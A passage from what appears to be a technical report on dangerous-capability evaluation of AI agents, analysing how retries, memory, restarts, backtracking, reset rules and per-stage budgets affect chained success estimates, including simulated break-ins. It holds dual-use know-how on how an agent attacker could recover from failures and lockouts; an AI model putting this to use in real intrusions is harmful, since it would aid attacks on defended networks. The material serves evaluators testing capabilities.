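To find out what memory does, one has to run matched retries, in which the agents share the same failed first try and only the memory differs. Bai, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *VRL-Bench*, did this with three models on two sets of web tasks: MiniWoB, which consists of short exercises in using web pages, and WebShop, in which the agent has to buy a suitable product. Each agent had up to six tries. The researchers compared restarts with three ways of carrying notes forward. Reflexion adds a written reflection after each failure, Dynamic Cheatsheet keeps rewriting a single sheet of advice, and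 ACE adds entries to a playbook. (The versions of the last two were adaptations that used only failures from the current case.)

| Success within six tries (%) | Restart | Reflexion | Dynamic Cheatsheet | ACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniWoB, DeepSeek V4 Flash | 87.3 | 88.9 | 85.8 | 89.4 |
| MiniWoB, GPT-5.4 nano | 82.5 | 85.9 | 81.6 | 84.5 |
| MiniWoB, GLM-4.7 FlashX | 82.5 | 81.2 | 79.2 | 82.7 |
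| WebShop, DeepSeek V4 Flash | 45.0 | 51.0 | 46.0 | 59.0 |
| WebShop, GPT-5.4 nano | 39.0 | 55.0 | 45.0 | 50.0 |
| WebShop, GLM-4.7 FlashX | 50.0 | 46.0 | 39.0 | 45.0 |

Notes did better than restarts in 11 of the 18 comparisons. Some of the differences are small enough to be chance, but others are clear, in both directions. Reflexion added 16 points for GPT-5.4 nano on WebShop (95% interval 8 to 25), while GLM-4.7 FlashX did 11 points worse there with Dynamic Cheatsheet. The comparison also slightly favors notes, because every method gets the same number of tries but not the same number of tokens. Under a token budget, an agent that uses tokens to write and read notes would get fewer tries.

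Bai and colleagues also varied how often an agent saw its own notes. On 134 household tasks described in text, an older model, GPT-4o mini, succeeded within six tries on 76.1% when it always saw them, 74.6% when it never did, and 81.3% when the researchers withheld them a quarter of the time. These results are too close to rank with confidence. But without notes, the agents exactly repeated an earlier failed sequence of actions in 37.6% of later tries, compared with 10.9% when they saw the notes. No exact repeat succeeded, but only about a fifth of the tries with a new sequence did, so notes that merely make the agent do something different are of limited use.

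The researchers then built a method that has a model list several plans and divide the remaining tries among them. Its success rate was 1.6 to 17 points higher than that of restarts across all six settings, although the gains for GLM-4.7 FlashX could be due to chance. This may be because the agent doesn't commit all its remaining tries to one explanation of the failure.

Memory doesn't help an agent that has misunderstood why it failed. *LongPuzzleBench* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on puzzle games played with a mouse. In one game, the player moves screws between holes to release boards. Moving a screw without releasing a board uses up a free hole, and the level is lost when none remain. The game doesn't display a message when this happens, and further moves have no effect.

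After failing the hard levels, agents tried again on a reset board with their memory cleared, with it intact, or with a summary they had written of the failure. Across three GPT-5.6 models, none of the 126 retries completed the level within five minutes, and 79% ended in exactly the same dead end. The first 24 summaries show why summarizing didn't help. All blamed the controls or missing observations, for instance by supposing a click had not registered. None mentioned that the free holes had run out, and none proposed a different plan.

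Memory seems to help when the record contains a clue to the cause of the failure and the agent interprets it correctly, as Claude Opus 5.5 often did with the robot readings. An evaluator can't tell in advance whether this will happen on a new stage, so they have to estimate p1 from actual retries. An evaluator making an inability argument should probably test both restarts and retries with memory, because an attacker can use whichever works better.

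Three retries may also be too few. In a run where it could also write code, GPT-6 Astra reached the same dead end in its first five attempts at one level of the screw puzzle, then solved the level on its eighth. An evaluator who stopped after five attempts would have seen no sign that the model could solve it.

### Retries in a world that the failure has changed

The robot and puzzle retries above began from a clean starting state, but real systems often can't be reset. In six of the other robot tasks, the agent had to continue from whatever scene the failed attempt had left. In one of these, the robot must weigh four items exactly once each on a scale that logs every reading. If it weighs an item twice, it can't erase the extra entry, so no later try in that scene can succeed. What a failed attempt leaves behind can also make a retry easier, for example when half of an installation is already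 correct and the agent only has to finish it.

Before a retry can help, the agent has to realise that the state of its environment has changed. Zhang and colleagues placed GPT-5.6 Sol in 24 lost positions of the screw puzzle. In 16 of them, it treated the rejected moves as missed clicks and tried other targets. It got back to a playable board in only 8 of the 24. When the researchers told it that the position was lost, it got back to a playable board in 23. It still didn't complete any of the levels, so knowing what to do after a reset was a separate difficulty from knowing when to reset.

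Clearing an agent's memory doesn't undo its changes to files. In *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer*, Jain and Vedam (2026) tested this kind of reset on four difficult issues from SymPy, a Python mathematics library. In long attempts, agents often began to produce invalid commands, and three in a row normally ended the attempt. In the test condition, the researchers instead cleared the conversation at that point, kept the edited files, and let the agent continue with a short summary of its changes. None of these 20 attempts succeeded, compared with 1 of 20 in the normal condition, and the average cost rose by 57%. The agents may have been unable to recover from their bad edits. The issues may also have been too hard, since agents rarely succeeded in either condition.

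Retries in a changed world can also damage work from earlier stages, which requires a separate calculation.

### The best moment to restart

If an agent can restart, it also has to decide when to abandon a try. Suppose a try at a stage needs 1 unit of budget to finish with probability 0.2 and 10 units otherwise, independently of earlier tries. With a budget of 5 units, a single uninterrupted try succeeds with probability 0.2, because a try that doesn't finish within the first unit needs all 10. An agent that restarts after each unit gets five tries and succeeds with probability 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 0.67.

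Luby, Sinclair and Zuckerman solved the general version of this problem in *Optimal Speedup of Las Vegas Algorithms* (1993), which concerns computer programs whose running time is random. Let T be the cost of completing the task in one try. If the program restarts whenever a try reaches cost t, each try costs min(T, t) and succeeds with probability P(T ≤ t). The expected cost of reaching a success is

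E[min(T, t)] / P(T ≤ t)

When the distribution of T is known, no strategy uses fewer units in expectation than always restarting at the t that minimises this ratio. The ratio is the same as the expected cost per success in the discussion of attackers' budgets. In the example, restarting after 1 unit uses an expected 1/0.2 = 5 units, and never restarting uses 8.2. Restarting after 5 units uses 21, because most tries are slow, and the agent spends four more units on each slow try but stops before it can finish.

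The restart point that uses the fewest units on average isn't always the best one for a fixed budget. With a budget of 10 units, a try with no restarts always succeeds, while restarting after every unit succeeds only 89% of the time. An evaluator therefore needs to know the stage's budget before choosing a restart rule.

If F(c) is the probability of finishing within c units, Jain and Vedam give the success rate under a budget B as

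1 − (1 − F(c))^q × (1 − F(r))

where q is the number of complete tries of length c that fit into B, and r is what remains for a last, shorter try. They also prove that no restart point c below B is best for every task. If every try needs exactly c + 1 units, restarting at c always fails and an unbroken try always succeeds. If a try either finishes at exactly c units or never finishes, restarting is better whenever the budget has room for two tries.

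In one study, the effect of restarting differed greatly between two models. Each model attempted each of seven SymPy issues five times, with a limit of 30 model calls, and the effects of restarting were calculated from the recorded completion times. Restarting after 16 calls would have raised GPT-5.6 Luna's success rate from 82.9% to 85.1%. The same rule would have lowered DeepSeek V4 Flash's from 68.6% to 26.3%, because many of its successes came after the 16th call.

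Even the small gain for GPT-5.6 Luna came from a single failed attempt. The other four attempts on that issue had succeeded within nine calls, so a restart with 14 calls left had an estimated success rate of 4 in 5. Across all 19 issues eventually tested with this model, restarting at 16 calls lowered the success rate by 0.2 points, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

When nobody knows how long a try should take, Luby, Sinclair and Zuckerman proposed a schedule of tries with lengths 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4 and so on. Its expected running time is within roughly a logarithmic factor of the best possible, assuming the program can keep going until it succeeds. Jain and Vedam tested versions of this schedule with only 30 calls. GPT-5.6 Luna scored between 46% and 67%, while DeepSeek V4 Flash, the slower model, scored zero because no version included a try long enough for it.

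A program that monitors the agent and predicts failure might choose better moments than a fixed rule. Its accuracy alone doesn't determine whether restarts help, though. Suppose half of all tries would succeed if left alone, and the monitor raises an alarm in 90% of the failing tries and 10% of the successful ones. If a restart succeeds with probability p, acting on the alarms changes the success rate by

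0.5 × 0.9 × p − 0.5 × 0.1 × (1 − p) = 0.5p − 0.05

With the same monitor, the change loses 5 points if the remaining budget is too small for a fresh try to succeed, and gains 35 points if a fresh try would succeed 80% of the time.

The decision to retry is easier when an attempt has already ended by itself, because restarting gives up no chance of success. On the four difficult issues, most attempts with a 60-call limit broke down in invalid commands before using all their calls. Giving the unused calls to a fresh attempt raised the calculated success rate from 5% to 9%.

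## Going back to an earlier stage, and what a failure erases

An agent backtracks when it chooses to redo an earlier stage because it suspects that its work there is poor. A failure can also force the agent back, for example when a crashed installation wipes the server, or when defenders notice an intrusion and lock the agent out of the network. The agent then has to repeat stages it had completed properly. Both kinds of return use up budget. An ordinary stage trial contains neither, because it starts after the earlier stages and ends at the next milestone.

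### When a failure sends the agent back

A reset rule determines how much completed progress a failure erases. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues built a model around this rule, in which an agent has B attempts to pass k stages in order. Each try at a stage uses one attempt, whether it succeeds or not. A success moves the agent on to the next stage. After a failure, an agent under "full reset" starts again from stage 1, while an agent that keeps all its progress tries the same stage again. Checkpoints after some stages give rules between these two.

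Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. Under full reset, the agent finishes only if it passes all k stages in a row. With B attempts, such a run of successes can begin at attempt 1, at attempt 2, and so on up to attempt B − k + 1. Each of these windows succeeds with probability pᵏ, so the chance that at least one does is at most (B − k + 1) × pᵏ. When B is much larger than k, this is about

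B × pᵏ

If the agent keeps all its progress, the k successes can fall anywhere among the B attempts, with failures in between. The number of ways to choose k attempts out of B is close to Bᵏ/k! when B is large, and each choice again has probability pᵏ. The chance of finishing is therefore about

(Bp)ᵏ / k!

Both formulas are accurate only when B is large and p is small. They also add up the chances of many windows, which counts an outcome twice if two windows succeed, so such outcomes must be rare. Under full reset, they are rare if B × pᵏ is small. If the agent keeps its progress, Bp must be small, which means that the agent would usually not pass even one stage with its whole budget. According to the formulas, doubling B in a four-stage task doubles the chance of finishing under full reset and multiplies it by 16 if the agent keeps its progress.

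For small budgets, it is better to count the windows exactly. With four stages and ten attempts, there are 10 − 4 + 1 = 7 windows under full reset and 210 ways to choose four attempts out of ten. The table adds two rules with a single checkpoint, and the exact chance of finishing if each attempt has a 10% chance of success.

| What a failure erases | Windows in 10 attempts | Finishes within 10 attempts | Finishes within 300 attempts |
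|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 7 | 0.06% | 2.6% |
| Everything since a checkpoint after stage 3 | 28 | 0.21% | 23% |
| Everything since a checkpoint after stage 2 | 28 | 0.24% | 76% |
| Nothing | 210 | 1.3% | over 99.9% |

Multiplying the four single-attempt success rates gives 0.01% in every row. That figure is correct for an agent that stops at its first failure, but for an agent with ten attempts it is too low by a factor of 6 to 128, depending only on the reset rule.

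With 300 attempts, where the checkpoint goes matters a great deal. At these success rates, the agent needs 10 attempts on average to pass one stage, 110 to pass two in a row and 1,110 to pass three in a row. A checkpoint after stage 3 protects finished work but leaves three stages that the agent must pass in a row. A checkpoint in the middle leaves two stretches of two stages, and the agent can usually get through both. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues prove more generally that, as the budget grows, the agent becomes nearly certain to pass the short stretches, and the longest stretches without a checkpoint determine the remaining risk.

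### What forty failures can rule out

Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues then applied the model to published results from the "Implement paper" task, on which Gemini 1.0 models failed all ten trials at each of four stages. They asked how many attempts an agent could have before its chance of completing the task might exceed 1%, at 97.5% confidence.

An agent that succeeds 8.8% of the time at every stage would still fail all forty trials 2.5% of the time, so forty failures don't rule out a success rate that high at this confidence level. Such an agent has a 0.006% chance of passing four stages in a row. Under full reset, 169 attempts contain 166 windows of four consecutive attempts, and the chances for those windows add up to just under 1%. This sum slightly overstates the risk, because a new pass can begin only after the previous one has failed, and a failed pass sometimes takes more than one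 attempt. A computer-assisted proof that uses the exact risk raises the limit from 169 attempts to 185.

If the agent keeps its progress, the same record covers only 10 attempts. At an 8.8% success rate per attempt, the chance of finishing is about 0.8% within 10 attempts and 1.2% within 11. The agent needs at least four attempts to finish, so a budget of 10 allows six failures.

So a developer who wants to use the figure of 169 has to show that a failure really does erase everything. For an agent that saves its files as it works, the figure of 10 is closer to the truth. It is also the safer one to use when nobody knows the reset rule. The gap between the two rules can be much larger than in this example. With ten failures at each of six stages, the model covers 222,455 attempts under full reset and 31 with all progress kept. With three stages, it covers 8 and 4. (How many trials each stage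 needs is a separate question about the evaluator's budget.)

In these figures, an attempt is a whole try at one stage, not a full run, and may contain many steps and repaired errors. If the evaluator stopped each stage trial after b tokens, ten attempts would correspond to a full-run budget of at most 10b. Under full reset, the record covers 166 independent full runs that each end at the first failure, and most of those would consist of a single attempt.

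#### What the model assumes

The calculation assumes that the agent can't skip a stage or take another route, and that a failure erases all progress on a half-finished stretch. Højmark and colleagues' results show how much other routes can matter. When a full run counted as successful only if the agent submitted the right value at every milestone in order, the chained estimate was consistent with the full-run success rate on nine of ten tasks. When only the final answer counted, the estimate was too low on seven of the ten, even though they had chosen tasks whose stages depend on one another.

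It also needs the transport assumption, that success rates in deployment are no higher than in the stage trials. This must hold whatever has happened before, not just on average. A hidden fact, such as which version of a program the target runs, can break the assumption. As with the two steps that depend on the same coin, it can make success at stage 2 certain once the agent has passed stage 1, even if each stage rarely succeeds in separate trials. An agent that learns from failed tries can also break the assumption, if a later try succeeds more often than the tested one.

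The bound still holds if the chance is lower in deployment, but it is looser. The chance could be lower after a forced return, for example if the defenders who locked the agent out also closed the route it first used.

### When the agent goes back to repair poor work

In this model, an agent has no reason to redo a stage it has passed, because all passes count the same. But real milestone checks also let poor work through.

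Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Failure as a Process*, studied 1,184 failed runs of coding agents on command-line tasks. For each run, human annotators working from a language model's draft marked three moments: the error that decided the outcome, the point after which the agent never got back on course, and the first visible sign of trouble. Half of the runs had reached the decisive error by step 7, the point of no return by about step 12, and the first visible sign by about step 16. A stage that ends between the error and its first sign can pass its check with the error inside. (The models date from 2025, and the annotators called an error unrecoverable because the agent hadn't recovered from it, which doesn't prove that nobody could have.)

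This small example shows how poor work affects a chained estimate. Stage 1 takes one unit and always passes its check, but the work is sound only half the time. Each unit the agent uses on stage 2 has a 0.5 probability of success if the stage 1 work is sound, and no chance if it is poor. The agent has 6 units for the full run and can't tell sound work from poor work except by trying stage 2.

Suppose the agent redoes stage 1 whenever it has failed twice at stage 2. It spends one unit on stage 1 and two on stage 2, and this succeeds with probability 0.5 × (1 − 0.5²) = 0.375. If it fails, the agent has 3 units left, enough to do the same again. The chance of completing the full run is

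1 − (1 − 0.375)² = 0.61

Going back after two failures is the best plan here. The agent's first failure at stage 2 lowers the probability that its stage 1 work is sound from 1/2 to 1/3, and the second lowers it to 1/5. With 3 units left, carrying on would succeed 17.5% of the time, while redoing stage 1 and trying stage 2 twice more would succeed 37.5% of the time. Going back after one failure, or after three, lowers the full-run success rate to 58%.

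Now suppose an evaluator tests the stages separately. Every trial of stage 1 passes, so the chained estimate equals the success rate of the stage-2 trials. The evaluator allows each of these trials 5 units, which is what a full run has left after stage 1. If the trials start from the agent's own earlier work and the agent can't go back, half of them cannot succeed, and the success rate is 0.5 × (1 − 0.5⁵) = 0.48. If they start from an expert's work, which is always sound, the rate is 1 − 0.5⁵ = 0.97. Both estimates are wrong even though the stage limit is correct.

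The evaluator can fix this by starting from the agent's own work, letting the agent redo stage 1 during the trial, and counting each redo as one unit. The agent then tries stage 2 twice, redoes stage 1, and tries stage 2 twice more. This uses 5 units and succeeds with probability 0.61, the same as the full run.

| Stage-2 trial with 5 units | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Agent's own earlier work, no going back | 0.48 |
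| Agent's own earlier work, going back costs one unit | 0.61 |
| Agent's own earlier work, going back is free | 0.71 |
| Expert's work, no going back | 0.97 |
| Expert's work, going back costs one unit | 0.84 |
| Full run with 6 units | 0.61 |

If the evaluator resets stage 1 for the agent without counting it against the agent's budget, the agent gets a fifth try at stage 2 and the estimate is too high. Letting the agent backtrack from an expert's work doesn't help much either, because the agent still starts with better work than it would have produced, although it sometimes discards that work after two unlucky tries.

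The evaluator should also draw a fresh example of the agent's earlier work for every trial. If they reused one successful stage-1 trial, every stage-2 trial would start from the same work, and the measured rate would be close to 0.97 if that work was sound or exactly zero if it was poor.

These errors compound in a longer task. If a task had five such pairs of stages, each with its own 6 units, the true success rate would be 8.4%. Trials that start from the agent's own work without backtracking would give an estimate of 2.7%, and trials that start from an expert's work would give 85%.

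#### Why more retries at the same stage don't help

Giving the agent more tries at each stage does not remove the need to backtrack. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, analysed a procedure in which a model tries a step until a check accepts the result, keeps that result and moves on. They proved that more tries make the model less likely to get stuck but do not change the quality of the accepted results. Suppose a check accepts 40% of tries and a quarter of what it accepts is wrong. The model gets past the check 40% of the time with one try and 92% of the time with five, but a quarter of the accepted results are wrong either way. Over ten steps, every accepted result would be right at most 6% of the time, however many tries the model had.

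Their analysis leaves out later repair. The 6% ceiling doesn't apply to an agent that can return to accepted work and replace it, which is why backtracking raises the success rate from 0.48 to 0.61 in the example above.

### Allowing backtracking inside a stage trial

To let an agent go back during a stage trial, the evaluator has to prepare more than the finished result of the earlier stages. If stage 1 was setting up a server, the agent needs the installation files, the passwords and the original instructions as well as the running server. The evaluator's software must also let the trial continue while the server is down, even though an earlier milestone temporarily fails its check. Finally, redoing the work must set the agent back as much as it would in a full run. If rebuilding the server in a full run would delete the agent's half-written program, rebuilding it in the stage trial must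 delete the program too. The reset rule therefore applies to backtracking, since it determines how much good work the agent loses by going back.

#### Whether agents use the opportunity

An agent that doesn't notice its error gains little from permission to go back. In *SecondChance*, Dokme, Avsian and Heck (2026) collected 129 situations in which an agent had just made a mistake during an ordinary task, such as enabling roaming on the wrong phone line. Most such mistakes give no obvious sign; in the roaming case, the tool returned a success message. Twelve models then continued from these situations. The best one recovered in 16% of cases without help and in 27% when told what was wrong and how to fix it.

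This test is stricter than an evaluator of dangerous abilities needs, because a run counted as recovery only if the model also finished the task and, when there was a user, told them about the mistake. But even correcting the mistake was rare. In one group of tasks with known fixes, the models corrected it in 10 of 228 runs. Telling them that an earlier action had been wrong, or which one, made almost no difference, but giving them instructions for the repair raised the number to 70.

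An agent can also complete a task without repairing an earlier mistake. In a set of tasks involving everyday apps, 40 of the 84 successful runs left the original mistake in place, including some with a duplicate payment. An evaluator who wants to know whether poor early work prevents success should therefore check whether the full task succeeds from the state that work left, not whether the agent repaired it.

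An agent given a tool for going back may still use it badly. In *Travel Back To Move Forward*, Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026) gave a small model, Qwen3-4B, a command that returned a text-based game to an earlier state. The agent's total of 60 model calls had to cover the abandoned moves, the new ones and any notes it wrote about what had gone wrong. The command made little difference to agents that weren't trained to use it, and sometimes made them worse. One that the researchers had trained on the games with a standard method fell from 54.6% to 51.6% on MineSweeper when given the command. Agents trained to use the command gained between 1.3 and 10.9 points within a single attempt, depending on the game.

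For these reasons, the evaluator should allow backtracking without requiring it. In the two-stage example, an agent that never goes back would complete only 48% of full runs, and its stage trials would also show 48%. But if the relevant attacker would watch the agent and tell it which earlier work to redo, the evaluator has to include that help in the trials.

#### Saved copies of earlier states

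An attacker who controls the agent's computer can save copies of its files and restore them later. Zhuang, Chen and colleagues built software that does this automatically (*AgentRewind*, 2026). It saves the files and the conversation before every call to the model. When the agent judges it is stuck, it picks an earlier point. The software then restores the files and conversation from that point and adds a short note about the failed attempt.

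On 82 long engineering tasks, this raised GPT-5.4's success rate from 62.2% to 87.8%. The runs had no limit on steps or tokens and ended only when the agent succeeded or when it failed the same requirement five times in a row, so the result doesn't show how much the agent would gain with a fixed budget B. After each submission, the agent also learned the first requirement it had failed, which makes it much easier to decide when to go back.

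Two further comparisons separate the effect of going back from the effect of trying more. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, another set of tasks, agents succeeded 78.7% of the time when they carried on from their current state, 83.1% when they could go back to a chosen point, and 70.8% when they restarted from the beginning with notes on their earlier attempts. The researchers also took 50 failed runs of the engineering tasks and continued each one in two ways. Carrying on rescued 8% of them, and going back rescued 30%.

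One of the engineering tasks shows why a full restart can do worse. An agent based on GPT-5.4 mini had to repair a library for reading astronomical images and then catalogue a set of files without changing any of them. Six of the files were broken on purpose. The agent repaired the library but ran the cataloguing program with a wrong setting, which overwrote the six broken files. When it carried on from there, it couldn't recreate the originals and met 9 of the 10 requirements. When it restarted from the beginning, it got the files back but lost the repairs, and after 26 restarts it met 8. When it went back to just before the cataloguing, it kept the repairs, recovered the files and met all 10.

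Restoring only part of the state can be worse than restoring nothing. When the researchers restored the conversation but left the files as they were, the success rate on the 82 tasks fell to 43.9%, compared with 62.2% for agents that never went back. An evaluator who lets agents backtrack in a stage trial would have to restore both the conversation and the files.

#### When the environment permits it

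AgentRewind restores only the files in the agent's working directory. It can't undo network requests or changes to outside services. Ye and colleagues also warn that restoring a simulated state doesn't reverse the real-world consequences of actions. So in a simulated break-in, an evaluator can reasonably let the agent restore the machines that the attacker would own, but the target's network should stay as the agent left it, including any locked accounts and triggered alarms.

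Some ordinary operations are also irreversible unless the agent has already made a copy. In another of Zhuang's tasks, the agent has to recover colleagues' lost work from the history of a code repository and delete leaked passwords from the same history. If it deletes the passwords first, it permanently destroys the lost work. A stage trial for recovering the work would normally start with that work still in the history, so it would miss this kind of failure.

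An evaluator can check in advance whether going back is possible. Dokme and colleagues did this for each of their 129 situations before testing any model. They showed that 57 could be fixed by carrying out the fix on a copy, and proved from the environment's code that 15 could not. They could not settle the other 57. Where they could establish exactly when repair became impossible, it was at the mistaken action itself, so noticing the mistake sooner would not have helped.

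If a full run doesn't allow the agent to redo stage 1, a stage trial shouldn't either. In the worked example, the full run would then succeed 48% of the time, and the ordinary trial from the agent's own work would be correct.

Backtracking over several stages is harder to include. A fault in stage 1 may not show until stage 6, and the agent may have to redo everything in between. To measure this, the stage-6 trial would have to start from the agent's own work at all five earlier stages and include enough budget to repeat them. Each trial would then use nearly as many resources as a full run, and the evaluator would lose much of the efficiency that made separate stage trials attractive.

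## Separate stage limits compared with one shared budget

Even if an agent never goes back to an earlier stage, stage trials can give an estimate that is too low or too high, as in the earlier examples with the server. This is because each stage has its own limit in the trials, while the stages of a full run share one budget. The direction and size of the error depend on how much of the budget each stage uses.

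Let Tᵢ be the completion cost of stage i, the amount the agent spends on that stage until it reaches the milestone. The cost varies from trial to trial, and it is infinite when the agent would never get there. A full run with budget B succeeds if

T₁ + T₂ + … + Tₖ ≤ B

Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues describe a full run in the same way, with costs counted in attempts. A stage trial with limit bᵢ succeeds if Tᵢ ≤ bᵢ. With the right prepared states, the chained estimate is therefore the probability that every stage stays within its own limit:

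P(T₁ ≤ b₁) × P(T₂ ≤ b₂, given T₁ ≤ b₁) × … = P(every Tᵢ ≤ bᵢ)

### Two inequalities

Suppose the stage limits add up to B. If every stage stays within its limit, the total cost is at most B and the full run succeeds. A full run can also succeed when one stage exceeds its limit and the others cost less than theirs. The full run therefore succeeds in every case that the chained estimate counts, and possibly in others:

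If b₁ + … + bₖ = B, then chained estimate ≤ P(full run succeeds)

Now suppose every stage has a limit of B. Costs are never negative, so no single stage of a successful full run can cost more than B. This time the chained estimate counts every successful full run, and it may also count cases in which each stage costs less than B but the total is higher:

If every bᵢ = B, then chained estimate ≥ P(full run succeeds)

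The second inequality still holds if each stage's limit is B minus the least the other stages can use. For example, if an agent has 12 attempts for three stages, and each stage takes at least one, no stage of a successful run can take more than 10.

### Three stages and twelve attempts

Suppose each attempt at a stage succeeds with probability 0.3 and the agent keeps its progress after a failure. It completes the full run if at least three of its 12 attempts succeed, which happens with probability 0.747. The chained estimate depends on how many attempts the evaluator allows per stage.

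| Attempts allowed per stage | Chained estimate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.027 |
| 4 (an equal share of 12) | 0.439 |
| 6 | 0.687 |
| 7 | 0.773 |
| 10 | 0.918 |
| 12 | 0.959 |

If each stage is limited to four attempts, the estimate leaves out runs in which the three stages take 1, 2 and 8 attempts, although the agent finishes those runs with 11 of the 12 attempts in its shared budget. If the limit is ten per stage, the estimate includes runs in which each stage takes 5 attempts, although the agent would need 15 in total, which exceeds the budget.

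The harder the stages are, the more the choice of limit matters:

| Success rate per attempt | Chained estimate, 4 attempts per stage | Full run, 12 attempts | Chained estimate, 10 attempts per stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 97.6% | 99.98% | over 99.99% |
| 30% | 43.9% | 74.7% | 91.8% |
| 5% | 0.64% | 1.96% | 6.5% |
| 1% | 0.006% | 0.021% | 0.087% |

AISI points out that evaluators who cap turns, tokens, time or spending implicitly assume that a larger budget would change little. In the top row, that assumption is reasonable, since the agent almost always passes a stage within four attempts. In the bottom row, the two chained estimates differ by a factor of 14. Evaluators mostly use chained estimates when full runs rarely succeed, so their cases are more likely to resemble the bottom row.

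### Cases in which the inequalities fail

The inequalities assume that the agent must pass the stages in a fixed order, that each stage uses as much budget in a trial as in a full run, that the prepared states reflect how the earlier stages went, and that the agent never returns to a stage it has passed.

If the agent can skip a milestone, even limits of B per stage can give too low an estimate. Suppose an agent cracks a password in 10% of trials, however long it has, and then always gets into the system. In half of its full runs, it also finds an unprotected copy of the data. The chained estimate never exceeds 10%, but the agent succeeds in 55% of full runs. Højmark and colleagues saw a similar gap in a scavenger hunt, where each puzzle led to the next file. Their chained estimate was 39%, but the agent gave the right final answer in 79% of full runs. It submitted every intermediate answer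 correctly and in order in 46%.

How much of its budget an agent uses on a stage can change if it knows its limit. In *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026), the agent is told after each step how many tokens it has left and is asked to plan again. Suppose such an agent uses 4 units on each of three stages when its limit is 4 per stage, but 6 on each when it has 12 for the whole task. It passes every stage trial, so its estimated success rate on the full task is 100%, but it fails every full run because it would need 18 units. To avoid this, the evaluator can give the agent the same budget information in a stage trial that it would get at that point in a full run.

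The prepared state can also change how much of the budget a stage uses. *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (2026), an analysis of AI systems for penetration testing (authorised attacks that look for security weaknesses), warns that hand-made starting states are idealised and cut off information that would pass between stages. An agent given an expert's tidy notes can use less of its budget on a stage in a trial than it would in a full run. It may use more if the trial leaves out a useful password that it would have found two stages earlier.

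*PentestEval* (2025) gives models experts' answers from the preceding stage in its stage tests, but has them work from evidence they gathered themselves in its end-to-end tests. Most of its stage scores measure agreement with the experts' answers, not how often models succeed, so multiplying them would not give an end-to-end success rate.

Even with the right costs for each stage, the estimate can be wrong if the evaluator ignores how the costs are related. Suppose that on half of all targets the first stage costs 2 units and the second costs 10, and on the other half these costs are reversed. A full run always costs 12, so it never succeeds with a budget of 8. An evaluator who tests each stage on random targets with a limit of 4 finds that each passes half the time, and multiplies the two rates to get an estimate of 25%. If the second-stage trials start only from states in which the agent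 passed the first stage within 4 units, none succeeds and the estimate is correctly zero.

If each stage instead needs little of the budget on the same half of the targets and more than B on the rest, the estimate is too low, as in the earlier coin example. Full runs succeed half the time, but the evaluator who uses random targets still gets 25%, even with a limit of B per stage.

Forced returns to earlier stages can make the estimate too high even when the limits add up to B. If a failure erases all progress in the example with 12 attempts, the agent needs three successes in a row, and its chance of finishing drops from 0.747 to 0.189. The chained estimate from four attempts per stage is still 0.439. Voluntary backtracking can make the estimate too low. In the earlier example of an agent that redoes poor work, the estimate without backtracking was 0.48 and the full-run rate was 0.61, even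 though the stage-2 trials had the largest limit that a full run could leave for that stage.

### How large the error is when success is rare

If each attempt has a small chance p of success, the first success is about equally likely to come on any attempt within the budget. For three stages, every combination of attempt counts has a probability of about p³, so we can compare the estimates just by counting combinations.

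A shared budget of 12 attempts allows 220 combinations of attempts across the stages. A limit of four attempts per stage allows 4 × 4 × 4 = 64, which makes the estimate too low by a factor of 3.4. A limit of ten per stage allows 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000, which makes it too high by a factor of 4.5.

For a large budget, volumes can replace the counts. With two stages, the possible pairs of costs up to B fill a square. The pairs that add up to at most B fill half of it, a triangle, and the pairs in which each cost is at most B/2 fill a quarter. For k stages, the corresponding volumes are:

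- Bᵏ for limits of B per stage
- Bᵏ/k! for a shared budget of B, which gives the earlier formula (Bp)ᵏ/k!
- (B/k)ᵏ for an equal split of B

The equal split is therefore too low by a factor that approaches kᵏ/k!, and limits of B per stage are too high by a factor that approaches k!. The common limit b that gives the right answer satisfies bᵏ = Bᵏ/k!, so

b = B / (k!)^(1/k)

| Stages | Equal split too low by a factor of | Limits of B too high by a factor of | Matching limit, as a multiple of the equal share |
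|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 1.41 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 6 | 1.65 |
| 4 | 10.7 | 24 | 1.81 |
| 10 | about 2,760 | about 3.6 million | 2.21 |

As the number of stages grows, the matching limit slowly approaches e (about 2.72) times the equal share. At 32 stages, it is 2.50 times the equal share.

These factors come from a simple model, not from measurements of real agents. Like the earlier formula, they hold only for large budgets and rare success at every stage. For three stages and 12 attempts, the formula gives a matching limit of 6.6, while the exact count gives about 6, because 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 is close to 220.

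#### Why no single limit is always right

The matching limit also depends on how each stage's budget use varies. Suppose each of the three stages always uses 5 units. A full run uses 15, so it never succeeds with a budget of 12. With a limit of 6.6 per stage, every stage trial passes and the chained estimate is 100%. A limit of 4 per stage, an equal share of the budget, would have given the correct estimate of 0%.

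Sometimes no common stage limit gives the full run's success rate. Suppose each of three stages independently uses 1 unit with probability 0.8 and 10 units with probability 0.2. A full run with a 12-unit budget has room for one 10-unit stage but not two, so it succeeds with probability 0.896. Multiplying the stage success rates gives an estimate of 0.512 for any stage limit from 1 to 9 units, and 1 for any limit of 10 or more.

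If the budget each stage needs varies smoothly and follows the same distribution, some limit between B/k and B, applied to every stage, gives the correct full-run success rate. But to find that limit, the evaluator has to know the distribution, and with that knowledge they could calculate the success rate directly.

### Giving harder stages larger limits

An evaluator can try to reduce the error by giving a hard stage more of the budget. Let Fᵢ(b) be the probability of passing stage i within b units. The fixed split with the highest chained estimate is one in which an extra unit would raise every stage's success rate by the same proportion:

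F₁′(b₁)/F₁(b₁) = F₂′(b₂)/F₂(b₂) = … = Fₖ′(bₖ)/Fₖ(bₖ)

Here Fᵢ′ is the rate at which Fᵢ rises with the limit. If the proportions differed, moving a little budget to the stage with the larger one would raise the product. (This assumes that every stage gets some budget and that each extra unit adds proportionally less than the one before.)

Suppose an agent has a total of 12 attempts across two stages, and each attempt succeeds 50% of the time at the first stage and 10% of the time at the second.

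| Attempts for stage 1 and stage 2 | Chained estimate |
|---|---|
| 6 and 6 | 0.461 |
| 4 and 8 | 0.534 |
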